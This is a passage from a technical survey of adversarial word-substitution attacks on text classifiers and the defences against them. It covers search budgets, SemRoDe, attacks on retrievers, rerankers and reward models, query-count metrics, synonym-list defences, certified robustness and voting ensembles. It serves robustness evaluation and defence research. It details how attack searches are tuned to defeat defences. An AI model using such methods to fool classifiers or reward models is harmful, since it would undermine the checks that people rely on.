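The obstacle is the number of queries, which grows in proportion to the length of the text for a ranked greedy search and with the square of the length for plain greedy and beam search. Yoo and colleagues also measured success under a range of query limits, up to 20,000 for a Yelp review and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, the ranked searches did best at small limits, plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose, and the genetic and swarm searches lagged behind. On SNLI, the ranked searches had no advantage at any limit.

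They advise an attacker with long texts or little time to use greedy search with importance ranking. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and beam or swarm search for the highest success rate on long texts when the search budget is not a constraint.

This advice serves people who need many adversarial examples quickly, for instance as training data. Someone testing a defence wants to find the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack can produce, and has little reason to stop at the ranked search when the texts are short. On film reviews with WordNet synonyms, the wide beam needed an average of 303 queries per success. The saving matters much more on long reviews. At nearly 10,000 queries per review, attacking 1,000 reviews takes about ten million queries, and a defence like RanMASK, which classifies 100 masked copies per query, would need about a billion classifications.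 The 2021 benchmark avoids this by capping queries at the number a greedy search needs.

### A defence attacked with searches it was not trained on

The classifiers in these comparisons had no defence. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, changed the search against a defended one. Their method starts by attacking a tenth of the training texts, using TextFooler or a similar attack with the ranked greedy search. They found that a classifier's internal representations of the altered texts form clusters of their own, apart from those of the originals. SemRoDe trains the classifier to bring the two groups together:

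loss = classification loss + λ × distance(originals, altered texts)

In its simplest form, the distance is the squared gap between the average representations of the original and altered texts. The weight λ sets how much the distance counts, and values of 0.5 or 1 worked best. In the main tests, with limits modelled on those of the 2021 benchmark, SemRoDe kept 39.0% accuracy under TextFooler on one-sentence film reviews, compared with 16.4% for FreeLB++ and 13.8% for undefended BERT.

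Formento and colleagues then tested attacks that someone who knew about the defence might try. They first inserted characters, a kind of change SemRoDe had not been trained on. The defence still helped, keeping accuracy at 58.8% compared with 48.0% for undefended BERT. They then returned to word substitution and replaced the ranked greedy search with three other search methods. In the table, "ordinary adversarial training" means training on TextFooler's altered texts with their correct labels but without the distance term.

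| Search | Undefended BERT | Ordinary adversarial training | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy (main tests) | 13.8% | 18.4% | 39.0% |
| Swarm | 13.6% | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| Beam | 15.6% | 23.6% | 28.2% |
| Plain greedy | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.4% |

SemRoDe stays ahead under every search, but its lead over undefended BERT falls from 25.2 points under the ranked search to 17.2 under plain greedy search and 12.6 under beam search. Ordinary adversarial training leads undefended BERT by only 2.4 points under plain greedy search. That is 12 of the 500 test texts, which could be due to chance.

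Formento and colleagues acknowledge a significant drop when the search changes. They suggest that altered texts made with a single search strategy are too uniform, and that a defence should train on substitutions in more positions and in a different order. This would mean that SemRoDe learned to resist the positions and order typical of the ranked search, as well as the substitutes themselves.

The plain greedy results don't require that explanation, because plain greedy search may simply be the stronger attack, as it was for Yoo and colleagues. Moving from ranked to plain greedy search removes 30% of SemRoDe's remaining accuracy, 32% of ordinary adversarial training's and 26% of undefended BERT's. Undefended BERT loses nearly as large a share even though it was never trained on altered texts and so can't have adapted to the ranked search. The beam search results fit the adaptation explanation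 better, because beam search lowers SemRoDe's accuracy by more than ten points without lowering undefended BERT's. But it doesn't lower the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training either, which also uses texts from the ranked search.

Beam and swarm search were probably weaker in this experiment than they could have been. Beam search should do at least about as well as greedy search, as it did throughout Yoo and colleagues' table, but here undefended BERT kept more accuracy under beam search than under greedy search. Formento and colleagues' general limit of L × K queries may be the reason. It allows 1,000 queries for a 20-word film review, whereas swarm search needed over 2,000 per success on such reviews in the earlier study. If the limit applied to these tests too, both searches would often have run out of queries, and SemRoDe's 28.2% and 38.6% would overstate its robustness.

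Formento and colleagues also varied K while keeping the ranked search, which lets us compare the two ways of strengthening the attack on the same defence:

| K | Undefended BERT | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 32.6% |
| 150 | 12.0% | 32.6% |

Raising K from 50 to 150 lowers SemRoDe's accuracy to 32.6%. Keeping K at 50 and switching to plain greedy search lowers it to 27.4%, even though the allowed substitutions are the same. The table also shows how a defended classifier's accuracy changes with K, which the 2021 benchmark did not. As K rises above 50, undefended BERT loses less than two points and SemRoDe loses almost seven, so a value of K at which undefended BERT levels off can still be too small for a defended classifier.

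SemRoDe gives no benefit at K = 1 but does at K = 50, whereas the benefit of purification shrinks between K = 12 and K = 50.

### A sixteenfold budget against text scoring models

An attacker can also keep the same algorithm and run it for longer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) gives the clearest recent demonstration, though not with a synonym attack on a classifier. It studies three kinds of model that give texts a score instead of a class. Retrievers score passages for how well they match a search query, rerankers re-score a shortlist of those passages, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers, often to guide its training.

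The comparison of budgets uses a retriever built on BERT. The attacker tries to make an irrelevant passage rank first for the query. The attacker's crude edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words, with no limit on similarity. Tamber and colleagues trained one of two versions of the retriever against single edits of this kind, penalising it whenever an edited passage scored higher than the clean one. They then attacked both versions with two beam searches, each of which expands every text in the beam into a fixed number of variants at each step.

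| | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Beams | 8 | 16 |
| Variants per beam | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum steps | 128 | 512 |
| Most candidates examined | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Success rate, ordinary retriever | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Success rate, trained retriever | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The training seems to prevent 87% of the successful attacks under the smaller search and 22% under the larger one, which has at most 16 times as many candidates. These percentages are consistent with a test of 291 passages, which would mean that the attack's successes against the trained retriever rose from 27 to 227. Both searches allowed the same edits at each step, but the larger one could make more edits in total, so it reached texts that the smaller one could not. The experiment therefore changes the allowed set as well as the search effort.

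Tamber and colleagues warn that a small budget can give a false sense of robustness, but they don't conclude that the training was useless. The larger search needed an average of 63 edits against the ordinary retriever and 263 against the trained one, with each failed attack counted as 512. The extra edits are a real obstacle for an attacker who pays for every query or wants the passage to stay readable. But the protection was narrow. With word swaps proposed by a masked language model, which are closer to BERT-ATTACK's substitutions, the larger search succeeded on 99.7% of passages against the same trained retriever, after an average of 46 edits.

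Some of those successes may not be mistakes by the ranking model. In one of the paper's examples, the attack tries to make a passage about trees rank first for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. After 113 word swaps, the passage's second half refers to coffee cravings and stimulation, so it is no longer entirely irrelevant. This doubt doesn't apply to the crude edits, which leave the second half as a string of garbled words.

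Strong training held up much better in the other two kinds of model. Against the larger search with crude edits, it cut the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 30.2% for a reranker and from 93.3% to 29.7% for a reward model. The study gives no small-budget figures for these models, so we can't tell how much better they would have looked. But the results show that a budget of this size doesn't always erase the benefit of adversarial training.

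The 87% and 22% figures can't be applied to a film-review classifier attacked with a list of synonyms. A synonym attack has a finite set of texts to search, and it may run out of useful ones long before it has tried 131,072. But the same method can be used to test the classifier, by repeating the attack with a much larger budget and checking whether the defence's advantage lasts. Most of the classifier tests covered so far did not include this check.

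### What an average number of queries measures

Some evaluations, including the 2021 benchmark, rate a defence more highly when attacks need more queries on average. Research on attacks that use fewer queries shows how much that number depends on the attack. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) try to reduce the queries used at the ranking stage. On an IMDB review, an ordinary greedy attack uses over 200 queries for ranking before it tries any synonyms.

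Their sentence-level method deletes whole sentences first. It picks the one whose removal lowers the probability of the true class most, then looks for the most important word inside it, dividing the sentence into smaller segments if it is long. The attack then tries WordNet synonyms for that word and, if the answer hasn't changed, looks for the next word. The replacement step is the same for every selection method in the comparison. These are some of the results on 1,000 IMDB reviews against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

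| How the attack selects words | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word (ordinary greedy) | 99% | 425 |
| Repeated halving of the text (BinarySelect) | 98% | 484 |
| Repeated division into six | 98% | 569 |
| Sentence by sentence, then division into three | 98% | 362 |

The classifier and synonyms are the same in each row and the success rates are almost equal, yet the average ranges from 362 to 569. If a defence had raised the average by that much, a reader might take it for an improvement of more than half.

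The paper's headline figure is a query reduction of up to 25.82%, but the reductions relative to ordinary greedy selection are less consistent. Its example of a fall from 484 to 362 queries uses BinarySelect as the baseline, and the fall from ordinary greedy selection is 15%. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, the sentence-level method cut the average number of queries from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. It did not reduce queries against Llama 3, and against T5 on Yelp it used more than the ordinary method. The attack that needs the fewest queries against one model can therefore be inefficient against another, and a ranking of defences by query count may change with the attack.

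Belde and colleagues average query counts over successful attacks only, which can make a robust model look easy to attack. On IMDB, the ordinary greedy attack succeeded on 99% of reviews against DistilBERT, with an average of 425 queries. Against DeBERTa it succeeded on only 70%, but with an average of 303. DeBERTa's average is probably lower because the attack failed on the hardest reviews, which excluded them from the count. Suppose half of a classifier's texts take 200 queries to attack and the other half take 800, for an average of 500. A defence that completely protects the harder half and does nothing for the rest lowers the average to 200.

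Including the failed attacks, as the 2021 benchmark does, removes this distortion but introduces another, because the average then depends on when failed attacks stop, which the tester sets through the query budget and modification cap. A more informative report would give accuracy under attack at several query budgets, as Yoo and colleagues' curves do for undefended models. A user who can limit an attacker to 500 queries could then read off the accuracy at 500, and a user who can't impose a limit could see whether accuracy was still falling at the largest budget tested. Such a curve would still describe a score-based attack, so a hard-label attack would need a separate one.

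## Defences trained on the attacker's own synonym list, and what certificates add

A defender can prepare for word substitution by training the classifier to give the same answer whichever synonym from a chosen list appears in a text. ASCC, DNE and SAFER all rely on such a list. These defences score much higher when the attack takes its substitutes from the same list than when it uses another.

In the extreme version, a defender gives a word and all its listed synonyms a single embedding. Swapping one for another then leaves the classifier's input unchanged, so an attacker who keeps to the list can't change any answer, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, report 71.3% for both on IMDB. The clean accuracy is low because synonyms of synonyms end up in the same group. When Jia, Raghunathan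 and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, grouped a 50,000-word vocabulary this way, one group held 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The defence may also fail against substitutes from outside the list, since they may belong to a different group.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

ASCC, which Dong and colleagues introduced, keeps the words apart but trains the classifier on mixtures of their embeddings:

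mixture = *w*₁ × (embedding of synonym 1) + … + *w*ₜ × (embedding of synonym *t*)

The list includes the original word, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The possible mixtures form the convex hull of the synonyms, which is a triangle when there are three words. At each training step, ASCC searches for the weights that most change the classifier's output, then trains the classifier and the embeddings to give the same output as for the original text. The search can follow gradients because the hull is continuous, unlike a set of separate words.

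Most points in the hull correspond to no real word, so ASCC adds a penalty that is smallest when one synonym has nearly all the weight. Dong and colleagues tested the penalty on a convolutional network (CNN), an older type of classifier that looks at short runs of words. Accuracy on IMDB under PWWS was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with it at the setting they chose.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) also trains on mixtures. According to Dong and colleagues, it starts from random weights, and the mixture may drift away from real words during the search. When DNE classifies a text, it pools the results for several randomly altered copies. SAFER does too, and it makes each copy by replacing random words with synonyms from its list. If the attacker has planted a damaging word, many of the copies will contain a different synonym in its place. The 2021 benchmark used 100 copies for each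 AG News text and 16 for each IMDB review.

### The same defences with shared and separate lists

In that benchmark, Li and colleagues tested all three defences on AG News twice, once with the attacker's list and once with a list of their own. The figures are accuracies under attack.

| Defence | TextFooler, shared | TextFooler, separate | TextBugger, shared | TextBugger, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
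| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Undefended BERT keeps 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, so each defence loses more than half of its gain when its list differs from the attacker's. The ranking also changes. With a shared list, SAFER and DNE are well ahead of RanMASK, which uses no list and keeps 37.9%. With separate lists, both fall behind RanMASK, and SAFER is level with FreeLB. None of the three reaches FreeLB++'s 51.5%, even with the attacker's list.

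The two lists still had much in common, although the attacker's came from embeddings adjusted for synonyms and the defender's from plain GloVe embeddings. Of the words in the defender's list, 69.7% were also in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Multiplying these percentages suggests that the attacker might use about half of the defender's synonyms.

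But this overlap is the share of the defender's synonyms that also appear in the attacker's list. The share of the attacker's substitutes that the defence had trained on would be more informative, and it could be far smaller. If the defender listed eight synonyms per word, for example, 73% of them would be about six of the attacker's fifty, or 12%.

The defender's list may have been worse than the attacker's, as well as different. Plain embeddings often place words with opposite meanings close together, so the defences may have trained partly on words that no careful attacker would use. A comparison between two good lists might show a smaller drop. There is little sign that the GloVe list damaged the classifiers, though, since all three had clean accuracy 0.5 to 0.9 points higher with it.

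Two tests of ASCC gave very different results. Dong and colleagues trained BERT with ASCC and attacked it using the same synonym list, which has at most eight neighbours per word. Under a genetic attack on IMDB, it kept 70.2% accuracy, compared with 16.4% for undefended BERT. In the benchmark, which used separate lists, 50 candidates and TextFooler, ASCC kept 19.4%. The list, number of candidates and search method all changed, so we can't say how much each contributed. Clean accuracy was also different, at 77.5% in Dong and colleagues' test and 87.8% in the benchmark. The purification paper reports 77.0% for ASCC, close to Dong and colleagues' figure.

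Li and colleagues conclude that future papers should assume the defender can't see the attacker's synonym list, because nobody can tell an attacker which synonyms to use. This is the right test for someone choosing a spam filter, but it can't replace the test in which attacker and defender share a list. No classifier can withstand every replacement, because if any word may replace any other, "dull" can become "brilliant", which changes the correct answer. A guarantee therefore has to specify which replacements it covers, and a defender who wants to give one has to train for those replacements. Testing with the shared list then checks the guarantee, and testing with a separate list shows how far the robustness extends beyond it.

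### Certifying a text with intervals

Jia and colleagues gave guarantees of this kind for small networks. They let every word in a text change at once, each to one of up to eight near neighbours in the synonym-adjusted embeddings, and use a language model to reject substitutes that make the text much less probable. They fix each word's substitutes from the original text and forbid changing a word twice, because the original genetic attack had neither rule and its texts could drift in meaning. The median IMDB review still has 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to check one by one, so they use interval bound propagation to calculate a range that must contain the classifier's score for all of them.

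Suppose a review consists of the single word "Great", and the attacker may replace it with "fine" or "super". Each word's embedding has two numbers, *a* and *b*. The classifier computes the score 2*a* − *b* and answers "positive" if the score is above zero.

| Word | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| super | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The method keeps only the lowest and highest value in each column, so *a* lies between 1 and 3 and *b* between 1 and 2.5. The lowest score these ranges allow is 2 × 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, from the smallest *a* and the largest *b*. Because this score is negative, the method can't certify the review, even though the classifier is right about all three words. The score comes from the point (1, 2.5), which lies inside the ranges but doesn't match any word. If training moves "super" to (3, 1.5), the lowest possible score becomes 2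 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the method can certify the review.

The two ranges form a rectangular box around the three words. ASCC's triangle fits them more tightly and leaves out the point (1, 2.5), so the lowest score in the triangle would be 1. But a box is easy to pass through a network. Each layer computes new ranges from the previous layer's, and the last layer gives a range for the classifier's output. Each layer can make the ranges wider than necessary, so the final range may be much wider than the true one.

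Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow:

loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the worst loss

The weight κ sets how much the worst case counts. They began with small boxes and enlarged them during training, because starting at full size lowered the CNN's certified accuracy by five points. They also let the network transform the embeddings before the boxes were drawn, so that it could move synonyms into a more convenient shape, as in the example. Without that step, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy.

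### Worst-case accuracy between two bounds

Worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy (the lower bound) and accuracy under attack (the upper bound) when both refer to the same set of allowed substitutions. Jia and colleagues measured both bounds for three versions of their CNN, using a genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
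|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 7.8 points |
| With randomly altered texts added | 0.3% | 35.2% | 34.9 points |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% | 0.8 points |

For the network trained with interval bounds, the gap is only eight reviews. No search within the allowed set could bring its accuracy on these reviews below 74.2%. The choice of reviews is a larger source of error than this gap, at about 2.7 points either way.

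The 0.3% in the second row is a lower bound on the network's worst-case accuracy, which could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The bound may be very loose because the network wasn't trained to keep its intervals narrow. For the same reason, a low certified accuracy is weak evidence against a defence that wasn't trained for the certificate.

Obtaining the guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% with ordinary training to 81% with interval bounds. However, certifying the 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, whereas the genetic attack took over three hours.

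The two bounds apply to the same robust accuracy only when the attack and the certificate use the same allowed set. Dong and colleagues also attacked CNNs trained with interval bounds, using PWWS without the language-model check, and found an accuracy of 69.5%. That is lower than the certified 74.2%, which would be impossible for the same network, reviews and allowed set. Most likely, PWWS used substitutes that the language model would have rejected. If so, the certificate still holds, because it never covered those substitutes.

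### Certifying a text with random copies

SAFER and RanMASK produce certificates by a different method, randomised smoothing. This method treats the classifier as a black box and uses only the share of randomly altered copies of the input that the classifier assigns to each class.

Masking is the simplest case. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of being masked in any copy of a review, and 80% of the copies are classified as positive. If an attacker changes two words, both are masked in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the copies, so the classifier's input there is the same as before. At worst, the change flips the other 19%, which leaves at least 61% of the copies positive, so the overall answer can't change. This holds whichever words the attacker chose, so the certificate needs no synonym list, only a limit on the number of changed words.

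With random synonym swaps, the proof depends on how many replacements two words share. Suppose SAFER has ten possible replacements each for "dull" and "drab", and eight are the same. If the attacker changes "dull" to "drab", the random copies can still match in 80% of cases, so the share of copies assigned to any class moves by at most 20 points. A class with 75% of the copies keeps at least 55%. But an unlisted substitute might share no replacements with "dull", in which case the limit is 100 points and the certificate guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues note that every certified defence they reviewed except RanMASK assumes the defender knows the attacker's list.

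In practice, the defender estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies to a system that counts the copies' answers, whereas the benchmark averaged their logits.

### How many words an attacker must change

A certificate for a whole allowed set holds only if the classifier is right on every text in the set. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, asked instead how many words an attacker has to change before the classifier makes a mistake. They bounded this number from above and below. An attack that succeeds with five changes shows that five are enough. If the classifier is right on every permitted text with up to three changes, at least four are necessary.

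The check on small numbers of changes is simple enumeration. With *n* words and *v* substitutes for each, the number of texts with exactly *r* changes is at most:

C(*n*, *r*) × *v*ʳ

Here C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* words out of *n*. Yang and colleagues allowed up to five substitutes per word, taken from HowNet and filtered by similarity. A review of 215 words, the average length in their IMDB data, therefore has at most 1,075 variants with one change, about 575,000 with two and about 204 million with three. Many words have fewer than five substitutes, so the true numbers are smaller. Certifying one review with BERT took three seconds on average for one change, four minutes for two and nearly two hours for three.

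They did this for samples of 200 texts. The table gives the share of texts for which no permitted change of up to *r* words fools BERT.

| Dataset | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |
| One-sentence film reviews | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| SNLI | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

Enumeration covers every case, so the lower and upper bounds are equal here. A single change can fool an undefended BERT on about one IMDB review in eight.

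For the upper bound, Yang and colleagues built a search that keeps several partly altered texts at once, as beam search does, and looks ahead for the most damaging position to change next. Allowed to change up to a quarter of the words, it fooled BERT on 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews, changing 4.52 words on average. With the same substitutes, TextFooler's search fooled BERT on 71.4% and changed almost three times the share of words. Using TextFooler for the upper bound would therefore have made BERT look more robust on both measures.

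Together, the two results suggest that about half of the reviews withstand every change of three words or fewer but not a larger attack. This figure is rough because the samples differ, but it describes BERT more usefully than the 89.9% attack success rate does, at least for a user who expects attackers to change only a word or two.

Yang and colleagues also had BERT classify 5,000 random alterations of each text, with up to a quarter of the words changed. For 90.66% of the IMDB reviews, BERT classified more than 90% of the alterations correctly. So although most reviews have harmful alterations, these make up a small share of the allowed set. This helps explain how SAFER can work, since a random swap is much more likely to undo the attacker's choice of words than to produce another harmful one.

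### Growth bounds in 2025 and 2026

Interval bounds are slow to train on networks that read a text word by word. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how quickly a network's outputs can change with its inputs. Their growth bound matrix, M, has an entry for each pair of output *i* and input *j*, and the entry is at least as large as the steepest slope of that output with respect to that input. If a substitution moves each input *j* by δⱼ, then:

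change in output *i* ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ × |δⱼ|

Suppose this sum is 0.3 for each of two class scores. The gap between the scores can then shrink by at most 0.6, so a text is certified safe if the right class leads by 1, but not if it leads by 0.5. Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss, which pushes the slopes down. The penalty doesn't refer to particular synonyms, so it could suit any list. For a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for interval bounds.

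Bouri and Saoud tested CNNs and BiLSTMs on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics. On IMDB they also tested BERT and S4, a newer kind of sequence model. For the certificate, they define a word's synonyms as its eight nearest GloVe neighbours within a set distance. But the attacks take their substitutes from WordNet (PWWS), the synonym-adjusted embeddings (the genetic attack and TextFooler) and HowNet (the swarm attack). Li and colleagues asked for this harder kind of test. Because the synonym lists differ, though, the attack results can't serve as an upper bound to accompany a certificate for the GloVe list.

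The paper's introduction reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7% more than interval bounds. But in the results, 84.3% is the BiLSTM's accuracy under the swarm attack, not a certified accuracy, and the network trained with interval bounds scores 67.6% in the same column.

The CNN with growth bounds has a clean accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for interval bounds, and is at least as accurate under all three attacks. Its leads under PWWS (0.4 points) and the genetic attack (0.6 points) could be due to chance, so the main benefit in those two comparisons is its higher accuracy on unaltered text.

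The BERT comparison is harder to trust. It lists 90.6% under TextFooler for the growth-bound model and 45.3% for FreeLB++, the same figure as in the 2021 benchmark. But it lists 9.5% for SAFER, compared with 39.5% in the benchmark. The rows probably come from tests with different settings.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. The tensor T holds a limit for each output and each pair of inputs, and the new bound is:

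change in output *i* ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ × |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ × |δⱼ| × |δₖ|

The added term can't be negative, so for the same M the new bound is never tighter than the old one and is usually looser, although they describe the result as tighter certification. The first term is enough by itself because M already covers the steepest slope anywhere. Any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training. For the BiLSTM, they also compute the bound only for the last step in each direction. A change to an earlier word reaches that step through all the steps between, so this bound alone doesn't limit the effect of that change.

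The tests use CNNs and BiLSTMs on the same two datasets, and again the attacks and the certificate use different synonym lists. The main claim is 90.7% certified robust accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points above the 2025 method, but this too is accuracy under the swarm attack. It can exceed the network's clean accuracy of 63.3% because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had first classified correctly. The 2025 paper describes using a random sample of test texts, and the new paper repeats its figures unchanged. Multiplying the new figures by clean accuracy makes the two sets of results roughly comparable.

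| Network and dataset, swarm attack | Growth bounds, 2025 | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, times clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

After this correction, S-GBT scores lower than the 2025 method in all four rows, and also under PWWS and the genetic attack. If the 2025 sample was random as described, the reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about ten. Most of that loss comes from lower clean accuracy, which fell from 72.8% to 63.3% for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers.

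## Defences that return votes instead of scores

SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text. They can return either the average of the copies' logits, as in the 2021 benchmark's main results, or the copies' votes. Returning votes instead of averages raises the defences' accuracy under attack by up to 47 points, because votes give a score-based attack much less information.

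For C copies, the two outputs are:

averaged logit of a class = (sum of the class's logits over all copies) / C

vote share of a class = (number of copies assigned to the class) / C

An averaging ensemble returns the class with the highest average score, and a voting ensemble returns the class with the most votes. In the benchmark, the voting ensemble also gives the attack vote shares instead of probabilities. RS&V makes copies of a text using random synonyms, as *SAFER* (2020) does. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) describes it as flagging a text as an attack when the vote disagrees with the classifier's answer for the submitted text.

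### How RanMASK counts votes

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe RanMASK in full. It masks a fixed share of the words in each copy, chosen at random, and leaves the masks in place, whereas purification refills them. The classifier has trained on masked texts, so it can work with the gaps. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker has turned "I really like the movie" into "I truly like this movie", and RanMASK makes five copies that each show three words:

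| Copy | Predicted class |
|---|---|
| I ___ like ___ movie | positive |
| I truly ___ this ___ | negative |
| ___ truly like ___ movie | positive |
| I ___ ___ this movie | neutral |
| ___ truly like this ___ | positive |

"Positive" wins with three votes out of five. Only two of the copies contain both of the attacker's words. Zeng and colleagues argue that a few surviving substitutes are often not enough to fool the classifier.

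As with any masking certificate, an attacker can affect only the copies that show a changed word. If a text has *h* words, each copy shows *k* of them and the attacker changes *d*, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is:

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

As before, C(*h*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *h*. The winning class can lose at most β × Δ of the total vote, where β is the share of the affected copies that originally voted for it.

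With 90% masking, each copy of a 44-word news item shows four words. If an attacker changes five words, at least one of them appears in 39% of the copies. If the votes from those copies were split like the rest before the attack, a class that started with more than about 83% of the vote is certain to keep its majority. Zeng and colleagues certify over half of AG News texts against any change of five words. With 5% masking, each copy hides two words, so a single changed word appears in 95% of the copies and no certificate is possible.

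### How a vote hides the attack's progress

Suppose an ensemble makes 100 copies of a negative review, and two substitutions together would fool it. For simplicity, every copy gives "negative" the same probability, and the ensemble averages probabilities instead of logits. The figures are invented.

| Text | Average probability of "negative" | Votes for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 100 |
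| First substitution only | 0.80 | 100 |
| Second substitution only | 0.70 | 100 |
| Both substitutions | 0.40 | 0 |

With averages, the first substitution lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.80, so TextFooler keeps it. The second then lowers the probability to 0.40, and the attack succeeds. With votes, the first substitution doesn't change the output, so the attack restores the original word before trying the second. It rejects the second for the same reason and never tries the two together. The review counts as correctly classified, although the voting ensemble would also misclassify it with both substitutions.

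Votes also make it harder to rank words by importance. If the vote stays at 100 to 0 no matter which single word the attack deletes, every word has an importance of zero, and the ranking can't determine which word to replace first. The attack can then succeed only if a single substitution changes some of the votes.

### Logits and votes on the same defences

In the 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues tested three ensembles on AG News, each with votes and with scores as its output. The accuracies under attack are for TextFooler, which reduces undefended BERT to 19.1% accuracy.

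| Defence | Clean accuracy | Averaged logits | Votes | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% masking | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

Clean accuracy is the same with votes and averaged logits, so voting doesn't seem to make the ensembles better at classifying unaltered text. With 5% masking and averaged logits, RanMASK's accuracy under attack is 2.4 points above undefended BERT's, which is within the margin of error. With votes it is 49.5 points above, so nearly all of RanMASK's apparent gain depends on the attack receiving votes instead of logits.

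The gain is largest when the copies barely differ. With 5% masking, the classifier receives almost the whole text each time and its output barely varies, so the vote is nearly unanimous and rarely changes. SAFER's copies differ in more words, but the replacements are synonyms, so the votes probably agree nearly as often.

With 90% masking, each copy of an average news item shows about four words, and many copies lack the words that reveal its topic, so the votes are more likely to split, perhaps 80 to 20. Any one word is visible in about nine copies out of 100, so a damaging substitute might lower the winning share from 80% to 75%. The attack can use that fall in the same way as a fall in probability. Vote shares still provide less information than logits, because the classifier can become less confident about a copy without changing its vote.

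Voting also reverses the ranking of the two RanMASK versions. Heavy masking is 16.4 points better than light masking with averaged logits, but 20.7 points worse with votes. When Hoang and colleagues lowered RanMASK's masking rate on AG News until its clean accuracy was similar to AdvFooler's, its accuracy under attack fell by about half, which agrees with the results for averaged logits. A developer who chose the masking rate by testing the voting version with TextFooler would pick light masking, which loses the certificate and has almost no benefit once the attack has access to the logits.

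### The same effect in a second defence

Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, found a similar effect in their own defence, RSMI. RSMI adds random noise inside the classifier and masks some of the words that most affect its answer, since an attacker is likely to have changed those. It runs the classifier five times and returns the majority class if the runs agree strongly enough. Otherwise, it makes 50 copies of the text with different masks and takes a second vote. For the main tests, Moon and colleagues replaced the second vote with averaged logits. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

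| Dataset and model | No defence | RSMI, averaged logits | RSMI, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 16.8% | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 23.9% | 74.1% | 86.1% |
| IMDB, BERT | 5.9% | 56.4% | 77.2% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.5% | 73.4% | 81.9% |

Voting adds 8.5 to 22.2 points, but even without voting, RSMI has a large advantage over the undefended model, unlike lightly masked RanMASK. Some of that advantage may still come from hiding scores from the attack. Moon and colleagues say they changed only the second step, so the attack may have received only a class, without scores, whenever the first five runs agreed. They also report that the two-step procedure raised accuracy for RoBERTa from 64% to 74.1%, and attribute this partly to the attack having more trouble finding the best direction.

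In another experiment, they removed the noise and the two-step procedure and masked words at random. With one word masked in each copy and scores averaged over 50 copies, the attack succeeded on every text that the model had originally classified correctly. This supports the benchmark's finding that light masking with averaged scores provides almost no protection.

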